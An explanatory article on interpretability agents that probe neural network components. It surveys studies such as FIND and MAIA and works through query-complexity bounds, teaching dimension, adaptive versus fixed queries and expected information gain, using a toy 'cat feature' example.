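# How many queries an agent needs to explain a neural network component

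## What a probing agent does and what counts as a query

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on part of another neural network to find out what that part does. The agent gets access to the part, a set of tools and an instruction such as "describe what makes this neuron respond". It tries inputs, looks at the results, revises its ideas, and eventually stops and writes an explanation. The number of experiments per explanation matters because each one takes computing time and a large model has far more parts than people could examine by hand. The lowest possible number is partly a mathematical question, while the number that present agents need has to be measured.

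The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations, whereas behavioural methods look only at inputs and outputs.

### Neurons, features and attention heads

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token.

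Barez and colleagues describe the easy case of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. When a researcher changes this neuron, the model's output moves towards or away from blue things. One word is enough to explain it, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity.

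The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting round this problem. It is a second, smaller network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations of one layer of the model under study, while letting only a few of its own hidden units fire on any token. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, the limit was 8 units out of 6,144. The SAE turns the model's activations h into a list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum:

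ĥ = b + Σ z_f · d_f

Here b is a constant and d_f, the SAE feature, is a fixed direction in the model's activations. The feature fires on a token when z_f is above zero. Dictionaries of features can be very large. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents search 131,072 features for a single layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT.

Features seem easier to explain than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) examined 50 random neurons and 50 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Another model then wrote explanations for 100 of each and used them to predict new activations. Its predictions were much more accurate for the features.

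An attention head, by contrast, moves information between tokens. At each token, the head computes weights over the tokens in the text, called its attention pattern, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the activations that later layers use. A head that always puts its weight on the token just before the current one is called a "previous-token head". Such labels can rest on weak evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labeled a previous-token head. Over 150 texts, the previous token received the most weight in only 42% of cases.

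Neurons, SAE features and attention heads are all components, and an agent can question any of them in two ways.

### Reading a component and intervening on it

The simpler query is a reading. The agent feeds the network an input and reads the component's activation to learn what the component responds to.

In an intervention, the agent changes the component and observes the model's output. One form is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, h ← h + α·d_f, and then lets the model continue generating text. The text that activates a feature can differ from the text the feature causes the model to write. For example, a feature may activate selectively on Portuguese text but do little to make the model write Portuguese, so Tan and colleagues test both.

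Activation patching is the other common intervention. In one example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model completes with "Mary". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and records how strongly it prefers "Mary". The second run uses a prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right ending is "John", and the experimenter saves the activation of one attention head. The third run uses the first prompt again, but the experimenter replaces that head's activation with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information about who gave the drink. If the preference doesn't shift, the head probably plays no part here, or other components compensate for it.

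### The loop

A hypothesis is a proposed explanation of what a component does, precise enough to predict the component's response to a query. For example, "fires on any word for an animal" gives a prediction for any text, while "something to do with animals" is too vague to predict much.

The agent starts with one or more hypotheses, chooses a query, reads the response, drops or amends the hypotheses whose predictions were wrong, and then chooses another query. In each round, the agent of Haklay and colleagues, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, analyses the last results, then writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, then proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. It works on circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, and studies the components one at a time. Such a strategy is adaptive because each choice of query can depend on earlier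 responses. In the older, one-shot practice, a language model received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation from those.

When to stop is the least settled part of the loop. In Haklay and colleagues' system, the run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments, so the agent judges when it knows enough. Tan and colleagues also let the agent decide how many queries to make and when to stop. Other experimenters set a query budget. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour, an agent could make up to five tool calls before it had to answer.

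### Two early agents: FIND and MAIA

It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a real neuron is right, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this problem by building more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct descriptions they already knew. A thousand of them act on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. Some of the numeric functions include complications, such as random noise in the output or an interval where the function returns meaningless values. The remaining functions imitate components of language models. In one group, a language model simulates a neuron that responds to a hidden concept, such as road transport. It takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the word relates to that concept. In another group, the language model applies a factual relation, such as country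 to capital, sometimes with an exception for one region.

The agent saw only inputs and outputs. It could run a function on several inputs at once and repeat inputs, and its instructions encouraged it to run many tests before writing a description. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) gives an example of such a search. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", notices that "car" scores highest, and then tries planes and boats to find out whether the neuron responds to all transport or only road transport.

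GPT-4 was the strongest model tried, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. For numeric functions, it had to write code that reproduced the function's values, and it succeeded on 33% of them. For the imitation components, a second language model read the agent's description and picked which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would score about a third. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on hidden concepts and 0.78 on relations.

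Poor opening queries account for some of the failures. The agents tended to begin with everyday words like "apple", "dog" and "car", and responses to those reveal little about a neuron for arachnids. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten starting inputs, two of them related to the function, its score on hidden concepts rose to 0.89. However, GPT-4 also scored 0.89 when it got the same kind of starting inputs and could run no experiments. Experiments helped on relations, where GPT-4 scored 0.74 with the starting inputs alone and 0.92 with follow-up queries. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the lead researchers, told Gordon that the agents often missed irregular parts of a function, probably because they sampled too little there.

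A year later, the same MIT group moved on to real networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which studies neurons in networks that process images. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as input, and writes short programs that can call several tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a large collection that activate the neuron most. Others generate a new image from a description or edit an existing one ("replace the dog with a cat"). MAIA's instructions are to list several hypotheses, test all of them, update the list after each experiment and continue until it has proved or disproved every one.

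MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the laboratory's own account, describes how MAIA used this loop to study one neuron. The neuron's top images showed people in formal dress, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA proposed three explanations: facial expressions, chins or neckties. Formal portraits contain all three, so more of them would not have shown which explanation was right. MAIA instead added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the neuron's response went up. Because the face was there before and after the edit, the tie is the natural explanation.

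To test MAIA more widely, Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. They used each label to choose new images that should excite the neuron, then measured its activation. The table gives the average activation on those images. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label neurons automatically, without an experimental loop. The human experts used MAIA's tools and labelled a quarter of the neurons.

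| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on every network and came close to the experts on two. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is clear only on DINO, so the experiments added rather little on the other two networks by this measure. MAIA did better with both real and generated images than with either alone.

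MAIA also sometimes stopped too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that excited the neuron more than any of the real images, then gave a label specific to that picture without testing anything else. Its instructions to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments may have contributed. That rule favours searching for the strongest response over searching for the boundary between what excites the neuron and what does not.

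### The units in which studies count

GPT-4 averaged 4.1 interactions with each function in FIND. The human experts who used MAIA's tools had a median of 7 interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hard ones. Interactions vary in how many queries they contain, so these counts don't show that GPT-4 experimented more efficiently.

Studies count queries in at least four units. The smallest is usually a single input to the network, either a text or an image. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Reading one text takes one pass, while the patching experiment with Mary and John took three. A tool call is one request from the agent to its software and may include many inputs. A round is one cycle of the loop, from choosing queries to seeing their responses, and may include many tool calls.

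| Study | Unit | Number per component or task | What one unit can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues, GPT-4 | interaction | 4.1 on average | several words or numbers |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues, human experts | interaction | median 7 | a program that tests many images |
| Haklay and colleagues | tool call | 14.2 on average | one tool applied to chosen prompts |
| Haklay and colleagues | round | 4.5 on average | about three tool calls |
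| Tan and colleagues | request | the agent decides | up to 64 texts |
| *Would this change your answer?* | tool call | at most 5 | 16 to 64 token positions, for some tools |

The two rows for Haklay and colleagues describe the same work, but one number is three times the other. The gap can be much wider. A single MAIA call for a neuron's top images covers the whole validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and so represents tens of thousands of readings.

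There is also no fixed factor for converting between tool calls and texts. Suppose one agent sends 64 texts in a single request and stops, and another sends 10 texts one at a time. The first agent makes a tenth as many tool calls but uses more than six times as many texts. Neither count reflects that the second agent had nine chances to choose a text based on earlier responses, while the first had to choose all 64 before seeing any responses.

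Responses also differ in how much information they contain. One query returns a yes or no, another returns an activation for every token, and a request in the system of Tan and colleagues can return the top features for each text along with their ranks in the full dictionary. Some agents also receive evidence without querying for it. *SAGE* (2025), a later agent for SAE features, starts with ten texts that strongly activate the feature and four initial explanations. The agent of Haklay and colleagues starts with results for ten prompts. A count of the agent's own calls leaves out this starting evidence.

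The narrow convention is most useful for theory. It defines a query as one input whose activation the agent reads, or one intervention whose effect it reads. Rounds then need a separate count.

### Uncertainty in bits

Besides the number of queries, it matters how much the agent learns from each response, which can be measured using probabilities. Before a query, the agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, and together these are its prior. After the response, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed response under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior becomes the prior for the next query.

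Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is over the whole set of hypotheses:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

The sum is over all hypotheses h, and entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3, so each doubling adds one bit. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. For example, four hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. When one hypothesis is certain, the entropy is zero.

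MAIA's neuron can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. Suppose it is equally likely to detect expressions, chins or neckties, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. Suppose also that adding the bow tie has a 0.9 probability of clearly raising the neuron's activation if it detects neckties, and 0.1 if it detects either of the others. After a clear rise, Bayes' rule gives neckties a probability of 9/11 and the other two 1/11 each. The entropy is now 0.87 bits, so this one response removed about 0.7 bits. Testing another formal portrait would have removed none if the response was equally probable under all three explanations.

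A slightly larger case is enough to bring out most of the theory. A feature fires on the sentence "The cat slept on the sofa." Eight hypotheses fit, and exactly one of them is true. The feature responds to:

- (A) the letters "cat", even inside a longer word
- (B) the word "cat"
- (C) cats in any wording, "kitten" included
- (D) any pet
- (E) any animal
- (F) furniture
- (G) sleep
- (H) any past-tense sentence

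All eight predict a response to the sentence about the sofa, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Without other evidence, each has a probability of 1/8, and the agent faces 3 bits of uncertainty. It may now write any sentence and learn whether the feature fires on it.

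## The fewest queries that can separate the hypotheses

An agent can always find the true explanation among those eight hypotheses in three queries, but no strategy can guarantee finding it in two. This assumes that one of the eight is true and that every response is a correct yes or no. Errors increase the number of queries needed. A different list of eight hypotheses might require seven queries, because the number depends on how evenly the available queries can divide the list.

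### The counting bound

A decision tree can represent any strategy for choosing queries. The first query stands at the root. Each possible response leads along its own branch to another query or to a leaf, where the agent stops and names a hypothesis. With yes-or-no responses, a tree has at most two leaves after one query, four after two and eight after three. If a query has |Y| possible responses, T queries lead to at most |Y|^T leaves. The agent can name only one hypothesis at each leaf, so it needs at least as many leaves as there are hypotheses. For |H| hypotheses this means

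|Y|^T ≥ |H|, and therefore T ≥ log |H| / log |Y|

where T is the next whole number up if the division leaves a fraction. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, give this bound in an appendix on ORACLE, their benchmark in which language models query hidden functions. With yes-or-no responses, the bound is 3 queries for eight hypotheses, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. Adaptive strategies can't beat it, because the tree already allows a different query on every branch.

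If every pair of hypotheses differs on some query, an agent needs at most n − 1 queries to separate n hypotheses. This is because it can always find a query that rules out at least one remaining hypothesis, whatever the response. *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Makhoul, 2018) therefore gives a query complexity between log₂ n and n − 1 for yes-or-no responses. For a thousand hypotheses, the range is 10 to 999 queries.

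### Eight hypotheses in three queries

"The kitten purred in the garden" is a good opening query because it splits the eight hypotheses evenly. C (cats in any wording), D (any pet), E (any animal) and H (any past-tense sentence) predict that the feature will fire on it, while A (the letters "cat"), B (the word "cat"), F (furniture) and G (sleep) predict that it won't. Either response leaves four hypotheses, and the table shows how the agent continues.

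| Kitten sentence | Second query | Response | Left | Third query | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | A dog barks at the postman | yes | D, E | A wolf howls at the moon | E | D |
| yes | A dog barks at the postman | no | C, H | The train arrived late | H | C |
| no | The catalogue is on the new sofa | yes | A, F | The table is by the window | F | A |
| no | The catalogue is on the new sofa | no | B, G | The baby is asleep | G | B |

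The exact wording of a query matters. With the similar sentence "A dog barked at the postman", H would predict a yes along with D and E. A yes would then leave three hypotheses, and the agent could need four queries in all. The sofa sentence splits the hypotheses evenly because it combines two unrelated triggers, the letters "cat" and a piece of furniture. An agent that tested each explanation with a separate sentence could need seven queries.

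Such an efficient strategy cannot reveal that the true hypothesis is missing, because all eight sequences of responses lead to some hypothesis on the list. Suppose the feature really responds to contentment, which is not on the list. It would probably fire on the purring kitten but not on the barking dog or the late train, and the agent would conclude that it responds to cats. To detect the mistake, the agent needs at least one extra query, such as "The cat hissed at the vet", for which C predicts a yes and contentment a no.

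### When each hypothesis fires on one input only

Now suppose there are n inputs and n hypotheses, and under hypothesis i the component fires only on input i. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) use this construction, with a single positive point hidden among n points on a line, to show how hard a search can be.

No query can split these hypotheses evenly. A yes identifies the correct hypothesis, but a no rules out only the hypothesis just tested. In the worst case, every response is a no. After n − 2 queries, two hypotheses remain, and one more query decides between them. The agent therefore needs n − 1 queries, which is 999 for a thousand hypotheses, while the counting bound is 10. A teacher who already knew the correct hypothesis could convey it with one example, by showing the input on which the component fires.

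A small group of such hypotheses is enough to make a long list require many queries. Bshouty and Makhoul describe the general argument. If every query has some possible response that rules out at most E hypotheses from a subset of size B, the agent needs at least (B − 1)/E queries in the worst case. For example, if a list of a million hypotheses includes 200 that each fire on a single, different input, E is 1 for those 200, so the agent may need 199 queries or more, even though the counting bound for the whole list is only 20.

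SAE features share some of this difficulty because they fire rarely. In the text-classification SAE that allowed 8 active units out of 6,144, the average feature can fire on at most one token in 768. An agent that tries random text will mostly get zeros, and each zero rules out very little. The agents in FIND had this problem when they started with everyday words. The figure of 999 is an extreme, because real features usually respond to many inputs and a language model can guess better than at random. Still, finding the first text that activates a feature can take more queries than working out what that text has in common with others that activate it.

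### What a known activating text saves

If each hypothesis predicts that a different single input activates the component, one activating text identifies the correct hypothesis. When the hypotheses are broader, an activating text still helps a great deal, because the agent can test variations of it.

Suppose a feature fires on mentions of years in some unbroken range between 1001 and 2000. There are 500,500 possible ranges, which gives a counting bound of 19 queries. But the range might be a single year, so an agent that tests one year per query and doesn't know any year the feature fires on needs at least 999 queries in the worst case. If the agent knows that the feature fires on 1500, the range must begin between 1001 and 1500 and end between 1500 and 2000. The agent can then find each end by binary search, testing a year near the middle of the remaining possibilities and discarding about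 half of them each time. Nine queries are enough for each end, so 18 are enough in total.

Wang and Dughmi consider a component that fires on every number above some threshold between 0 and 1. Binary search locates the threshold to within ε in about log(1/ε) queries. If the component instead fires only within an interval, which has two unknown ends and may be very narrow, locating it takes about 1/ε queries. Hanneke and Yang (2014) report in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that most hypothesis classes of interest to learning theorists behave like intervals in the worst case, an observation they credit to earlier work by Sanjoy Dasgupta.

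As another example, suppose texts differ in six yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are in English, mention a person or contain a number. A feature requires some properties to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. With three options for each property, there are 3⁶ = 729 hypotheses and the counting bound is 10 queries. However, 64 of the hypotheses fix all six properties, so each describes a feature that fires on only one of the 64 kinds of text. An agent without a starting text therefore needs at least 63 queries in the worst case.

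With one activating text, the agent needs only six queries, each changing one property of that text. If the feature stops firing, that property matters, and the original text shows which value it must have. If the feature still fires, the property is irrelevant. No strategy could do better, since 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses fit the activating text and separating 64 hypotheses takes at least six yes-or-no queries. MAIA's bow-tie edit also changed one property and kept the rest fixed.

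The activating texts that SAGE receives at the start can thus save more queries than the agent goes on to make.

### Teaching dimension

The contrast between the agent's 999 queries and the teacher's one example has a formal version. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who knows the true hypothesis and chooses inputs to show a learner, together with the correct responses. A teaching set for a hypothesis h is a set of such examples that fits h and no other hypothesis on the list. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever hypothesis is hardest to teach:

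TD(H) = max over h in H of ( min |S| over teaching sets S for h )

The eight hypotheses about the cat feature have a teaching dimension of 2. One example is enough for E (any animal), for instance, because a yes to "A wolf howls at the moon" rules out everything else. D (any pet) needs two. Whenever D predicts a yes, so does E, and whenever D predicts a no, so does C (cats), so no single example can rule out both C and E. A yes to the barking dog and a no to the wolf leave only D.

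The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the query complexity. Goldman and Kearns prove this in a few lines. When an agent has identified h, its queries and their responses fit h and rule out all the other hypotheses, so they form a teaching set for h. The agent can't have used fewer queries than the smallest teaching set contains. Hence

TD(H) ≤ Q(H)

where Q(H) is the query complexity. The agent usually needs more queries than the teacher needs examples, because it must choose them without knowing the answer.

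A low teaching dimension does not show that the agent's task is easy, because the query complexity can be much higher. If 1,024 hypotheses each fire on a different single input, the teaching dimension is 1 and the query complexity is 1,023. In one of their constructions, Goldman and Kearns add inputs whose responses encode the number of the true hypothesis in binary. With ten such inputs added here, the agent can identify the hypothesis in ten queries, while the teaching dimension stays at 1.

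Adding a single hypothesis can also sharply increase the teaching dimension. If a hypothesis that predicts no response to any input is added to the list of single-input hypotheses, the teaching dimension rises from 1 to n, because the teacher has to show every input to establish the new hypothesis. The agent's worst case rises only from n − 1 to n. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that whenever a list of hypotheses has the largest possible teaching dimension, one less than its length, removing one particular hypothesis reduces the teaching dimension to 1.

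The query complexity is at least as large as both the counting bound and the teaching dimension. Yin and colleagues state the reverse inequality for the teaching dimension, Q(H) ≤ TD(H), in Equation 5 of their appendix. This is wrong, because a thousand of the single-input hypotheses need 999 queries but have a teaching dimension of 1. The cat feature is also a counterexample, with three queries and a teaching dimension of 2.

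The mistake may come from the appendix's description of the teaching dimension as "non-adaptive" presentation. A teacher may choose different examples for each hypothesis, whereas what Goldman and Kearns call a universal identification sequence is a fixed set of inputs that tells all the hypotheses apart. The length of that sequence really is an upper bound on the query complexity, because an agent can ask every query in it. The appendix's separate estimates for circuits and ciphers don't use the teaching dimension, so this error does not affect them.

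### A closer bound and a practical strategy

Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, came much closer to the true number of queries with the extended teaching dimension (ETD). For every pattern of yes-or-no responses to all the inputs, including patterns that no hypothesis predicts, there is a smallest set of inputs on which at most one hypothesis agrees with the pattern. The ETD is the size of this set for the pattern that needs the largest one.

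For the single-input hypotheses, the worst pattern is a no to every input. Each input in the set rules out one hypothesis, so it takes n − 1 inputs to leave only one. The ETD is therefore n − 1, exactly the number of queries that the agent needs. For yes-or-no responses in general, Bshouty and Makhoul give these limits for an ETD of at least 2:

max(ETD, log₂ n) ≤ Q ≤ 2 · (ETD / log₂ ETD) · log₂ n

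A slightly weaker upper limit, ETD · log₂ n, follows from a strategy that Wang and Dughmi attribute to Hegedüs. For every input, the agent works out which response most of the remaining hypotheses predict. By the definition of ETD, the agent can then find and query a set of at most ETD inputs on which no more than one hypothesis matches all of these majority predictions. If all the responses match the majority predictions, at most one hypothesis survives and the search is over. If any response differs, it rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Each stage uses at most ETD queries, and the list can be halved only log₂ n times.

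Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for long lists of hypotheses. A simpler rule is to choose the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Bshouty and Makhoul show that, for n hypotheses, this rule needs at most ln n times as many queries in the worst case as the best tree, or about seven times as many for a thousand hypotheses. They also show that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better factor on every list unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The rule ignores how probable each hypothesis is, while expected information gain takes this into account.

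### The worst case and the average

An agent usually needs fewer queries than the worst case. If n single-input hypotheses are equally likely, the average is (n − 1)(n + 2)/(2n) queries. For a thousand hypotheses, that is about 500, half the worst case but still fifty times the counting bound.

Good prior knowledge can greatly reduce the average number of queries. Suppose one of the thousand hypotheses has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The agent tests that hypothesis first and usually finishes after one query. Otherwise it needs about 500 more, so the average is about 1 + 0.1 × 500 = 51. The worst case is still 999. A language model trained on a lot of text may have learned which explanations are common for a component. This can shorten its average search, but the search may still be long for a component that responds to something unusual.

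The strategy that needs the fewest queries on average may not need the fewest in the worst case. Suppose four hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent can write a yes-or-no query to test whether the true one is in any given subset. If it splits them two and two, it always needs two queries. If it tests them one by one, starting with the most probable, it needs one query half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, which averages 1.75. No strategy has a lower average, because the average number of yes-or-no queries can't fall below the entropy of the hypotheses, which is 1.75 bits here.

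### Adaptive queries and fixed sets

Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen (2026) prove in *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* that an adaptive strategy can do anything a fixed set of queries can, because an adaptive agent can ignore the responses and follow a fixed list. Whether adapting helps depends on the hypotheses.

For the cat feature it doesn't help. These three sentences identify the true hypothesis even if the agent writes them all before it sees any response:

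| Sentence | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitten purred in the garden | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| A dog scatters papers on the sofa | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The wolf slept under the table | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every column is different, so each hypothesis predicts a different sequence of responses. (A predicts a yes to the second sentence because "scatters" contains the letters "cat".) For single-input hypotheses, a fixed set must contain n − 1 of the n inputs, and an adaptive agent needs just as many in the worst case.

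By contrast, choosing each query based on earlier answers saves many queries when a feature fires on every year after some date. If there are 1,024 possible dates, binary search finds the right one in ten queries. A set of queries fixed in advance needs 1,023, because only a year between two neighbouring dates can distinguish them, and there are 1,023 such pairs.

The advantage of adapting can't be larger than this. A tree that needs at most T yes-or-no queries contains at most 2^T − 1 different queries, and an agent that doesn't adapt could ask all of them. For T = 10 the limit is 1,023 queries, which the example reaches.

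An agent can also work between these extremes by sending several queries in each round. With k queries per round, it can divide the possible dates into k + 1 groups and learn which group contains the right one.

| Queries per round | Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

If each round requires a slow, expensive call to a language model and an extra text costs almost nothing, 62 queries in two rounds may be better than fewer queries in more rounds.

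Kratsios and colleagues construct another case with a similar gap. In its one-dimensional form, the hidden function singles out one half of a line, then one half of that half, and so on for L levels, and its value rises at the centre of each chosen interval. An adaptive agent tests the centre of one half at each level, so it needs L queries. A fixed set needs at least one query inside each of the 2^(L−1) intervals that could be chosen at the second-to-last level. For L = 20, the adaptive agent needs 20 queries and the fixed set needs at least 524,288. Kratsios and colleagues also construct tasks in which working out the best next query from earlier responses is too hard for a network of limited size, so adapting gives it no advantage.

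### Choosing texts and writing them

An agent that can write its own inputs may need far fewer queries than one that must choose from a dataset. Wang and Dughmi illustrate this with points in a plane, where a hidden straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. If n points lie along a curve, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. An agent that can query only those points therefore needs about n queries, as in the single-input problem. If the agent can query any point in the plane, it can locate the line by a form of binary search, and the number of queries grows only as log n.

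The star number determines whether such large savings are possible when the agent must choose its queries from a dataset. It is defined using a starting hypothesis and a set of inputs. For each input in the set, some other hypothesis must disagree with the starting one on that input and on no other input in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set for any starting hypothesis. For n single-input hypotheses, it is n − 1. Hanneke and Yang show that many earlier measures of difficulty equal the star number in their worst case. The star number does not determine whether large savings are possible when the agent writes its own queries, since such an agent can quickly find lines in the plane even though their star number is infinite.

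An agent can also invent sentences. To separate A and F from B and G, it can write "The catalogue is on the new sofa", even if the dataset contains nothing like it. Researchers long regarded invented inputs as impractical, partly because human labellers struggled with unnatural examples. A neural network returns an activation for any text, but its response to a very odd sentence may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones.

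### Richer responses

The numbers so far assume that each response is yes or no. When |Y| is larger, each query can split the hypotheses in H into more branches, so the tree can be shallower. With four possible responses per query, the counting bound is half what it is with two. With eight, a single query might be enough for the cat feature.

Reading the activation at every token makes this possible. Consider the sentence "The wolf chased a dog past the table where a kitten was asleep beside a catalogue." If the feature fires on the words that match its explanation, each hypothesis predicts a different result:

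- A: "catalogue"
- B: nothing
- C: "kitten"
- D: "dog" and "kitten"
- E: "wolf", "dog" and "kitten"
- F: "table"
- G: "asleep"
- H: the past-tense verbs

One query now replaces three. In a real model, the result may be harder to interpret because attention heads carry information to later words, so a feature can fire on a word after the one that triggered it.

Yin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible ciphers, or about 88 bits, so identifying the right one would take at least 89 yes-or-no queries. But a single query can reveal the whole cipher if its message contains every letter, because the response shows each letter's replacement.

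A long response helps only if the hypotheses predict different responses. Yin and colleagues also consider a circuit of eight AND, OR and NOT gates, where a query sets four input wires to 0 or 1 and returns the output of every gate. With 2⁸ possible responses and about 10¹² possible circuits, they calculate a bound of 5 queries. (Their formula actually gives about 4.4 × 10¹³ circuits and a bound of 6, though it counts separately many circuits that no query could tell apart.) They suggest setting all the wires to 0 and then turning on one wire at a time, which takes five queries. These queries can't distinguish an AND gate on wires 1 and 2 from an AND gate on wires 3 and 4, because both return 0 all five times, although the paper states that the queries are enough for circuits without long chains of gates.

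For features that fire rarely, the most useful change is to test many inputs together, for example by asking whether a component fires on any of 500 candidates. If it fires on exactly one of a thousand inputs, binary search can separate the thousand hypotheses with ten queries instead of 999. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies queries about whether all the examples in a region have a given label. For points separated by a line, two well-chosen lines divide the points into four regions with about a quarter of them in each. The hidden line must miss at least one region entirely, so all the points in that region share a label. Testing both labels in each region finds such a region in at most eight queries, which settles about a quarter of the points. Repeating this labels all n points in a number of queries proportional to log n, while querying one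 point at a time can require a number proportional to n.

An agent could imitate such a query by putting many candidate words into one text and reading the highest activation, if the feature responds to the words out of context. If the agent instead sends 64 separate texts per request, the single-input problem with a thousand hypotheses still takes up to 16 requests, because the agent has to test nearly every input.

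A response that includes an activating input is even more useful. In *Bounds in Query Learning*, Chase and Freitag (2019) analyse a learner that proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. If the learner may propose only hypotheses in which the component fires on exactly one input, it can need as many proposals as there are inputs. If it may also propose that the component never fires, the counterexample must be the one input on which it does, so one proposal is enough to find it. MAIA's tool for finding the images that most activate a neuron serves much the same purpose.

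## Choosing the next query by expected information gain

Splitting the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible is a good rule when they are equally likely and every response is a reliable yes or no. Expected information gain (EIG) extends the rule to unequal probabilities, responses with many possible values, and responses the agent can only partly predict. A query's EIG is the average number of bits by which it will reduce the agent's uncertainty over the hypotheses. The agent can compute EIG before running a query, so it can score a list of candidates and run only the best one.

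### Two formulas for one quantity

The agent has a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, and each hypothesis gives a probability p(y|h) for each response y to the query. Together these show how likely each response is overall: p(y) = Σ p(h) · p(y|h). For every possible response, the agent uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior it would then have, and computes the entropy of that posterior, H(h|y). The EIG is the present entropy minus the average of these later entropies:

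EIG = H(h) − Σ p(y) · H(h|y)

In the cat feature example, the eight hypotheses are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. Only E (any animal) predicts that the feature will fire on "A wolf howls at the moon". The feature therefore has a 1/8 chance of firing, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of not firing, which would leave seven hypotheses, or 2.81 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, so the EIG is 0.54 bits. The table compares this sentence with three others.

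| Sentence | Predict a yes | Bits left after a yes | Bits left after a no | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitten purred in the garden | C, D, E, H | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A dog barks at the postman | D, E | 1 | 2.58 | 0.81 |
| A wolf howls at the moon | E | 0 | 2.81 | 0.54 |
| The cat slept on the bed | all eight | 3 | cannot happen | 0 |

The kitten sentence has an expected information gain of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no query. The sentence about the bed has an expected gain of 0 bits, because all eight hypotheses predict the same response.

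The other formula starts from the response. It takes the entropy of the response and subtracts the entropy that the response would still have, on average, if the agent already knew the true hypothesis:

EIG = H(y) − Σ p(h) · H(y|h)

The two formulas always agree. The probability that h is true and the response is y equals p(y) · p(h|y), and it also equals p(h) · p(y|h). Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, and averaging gives two expressions for the joint entropy of hypothesis and response:

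H(y) + Σ p(y) · H(h|y) = H(h) + Σ p(h) · H(y|h)

Moving one term from each side of the equation to the other gives the two formulas for expected information gain (EIG). Information theorists call EIG the mutual information between hypothesis and response.

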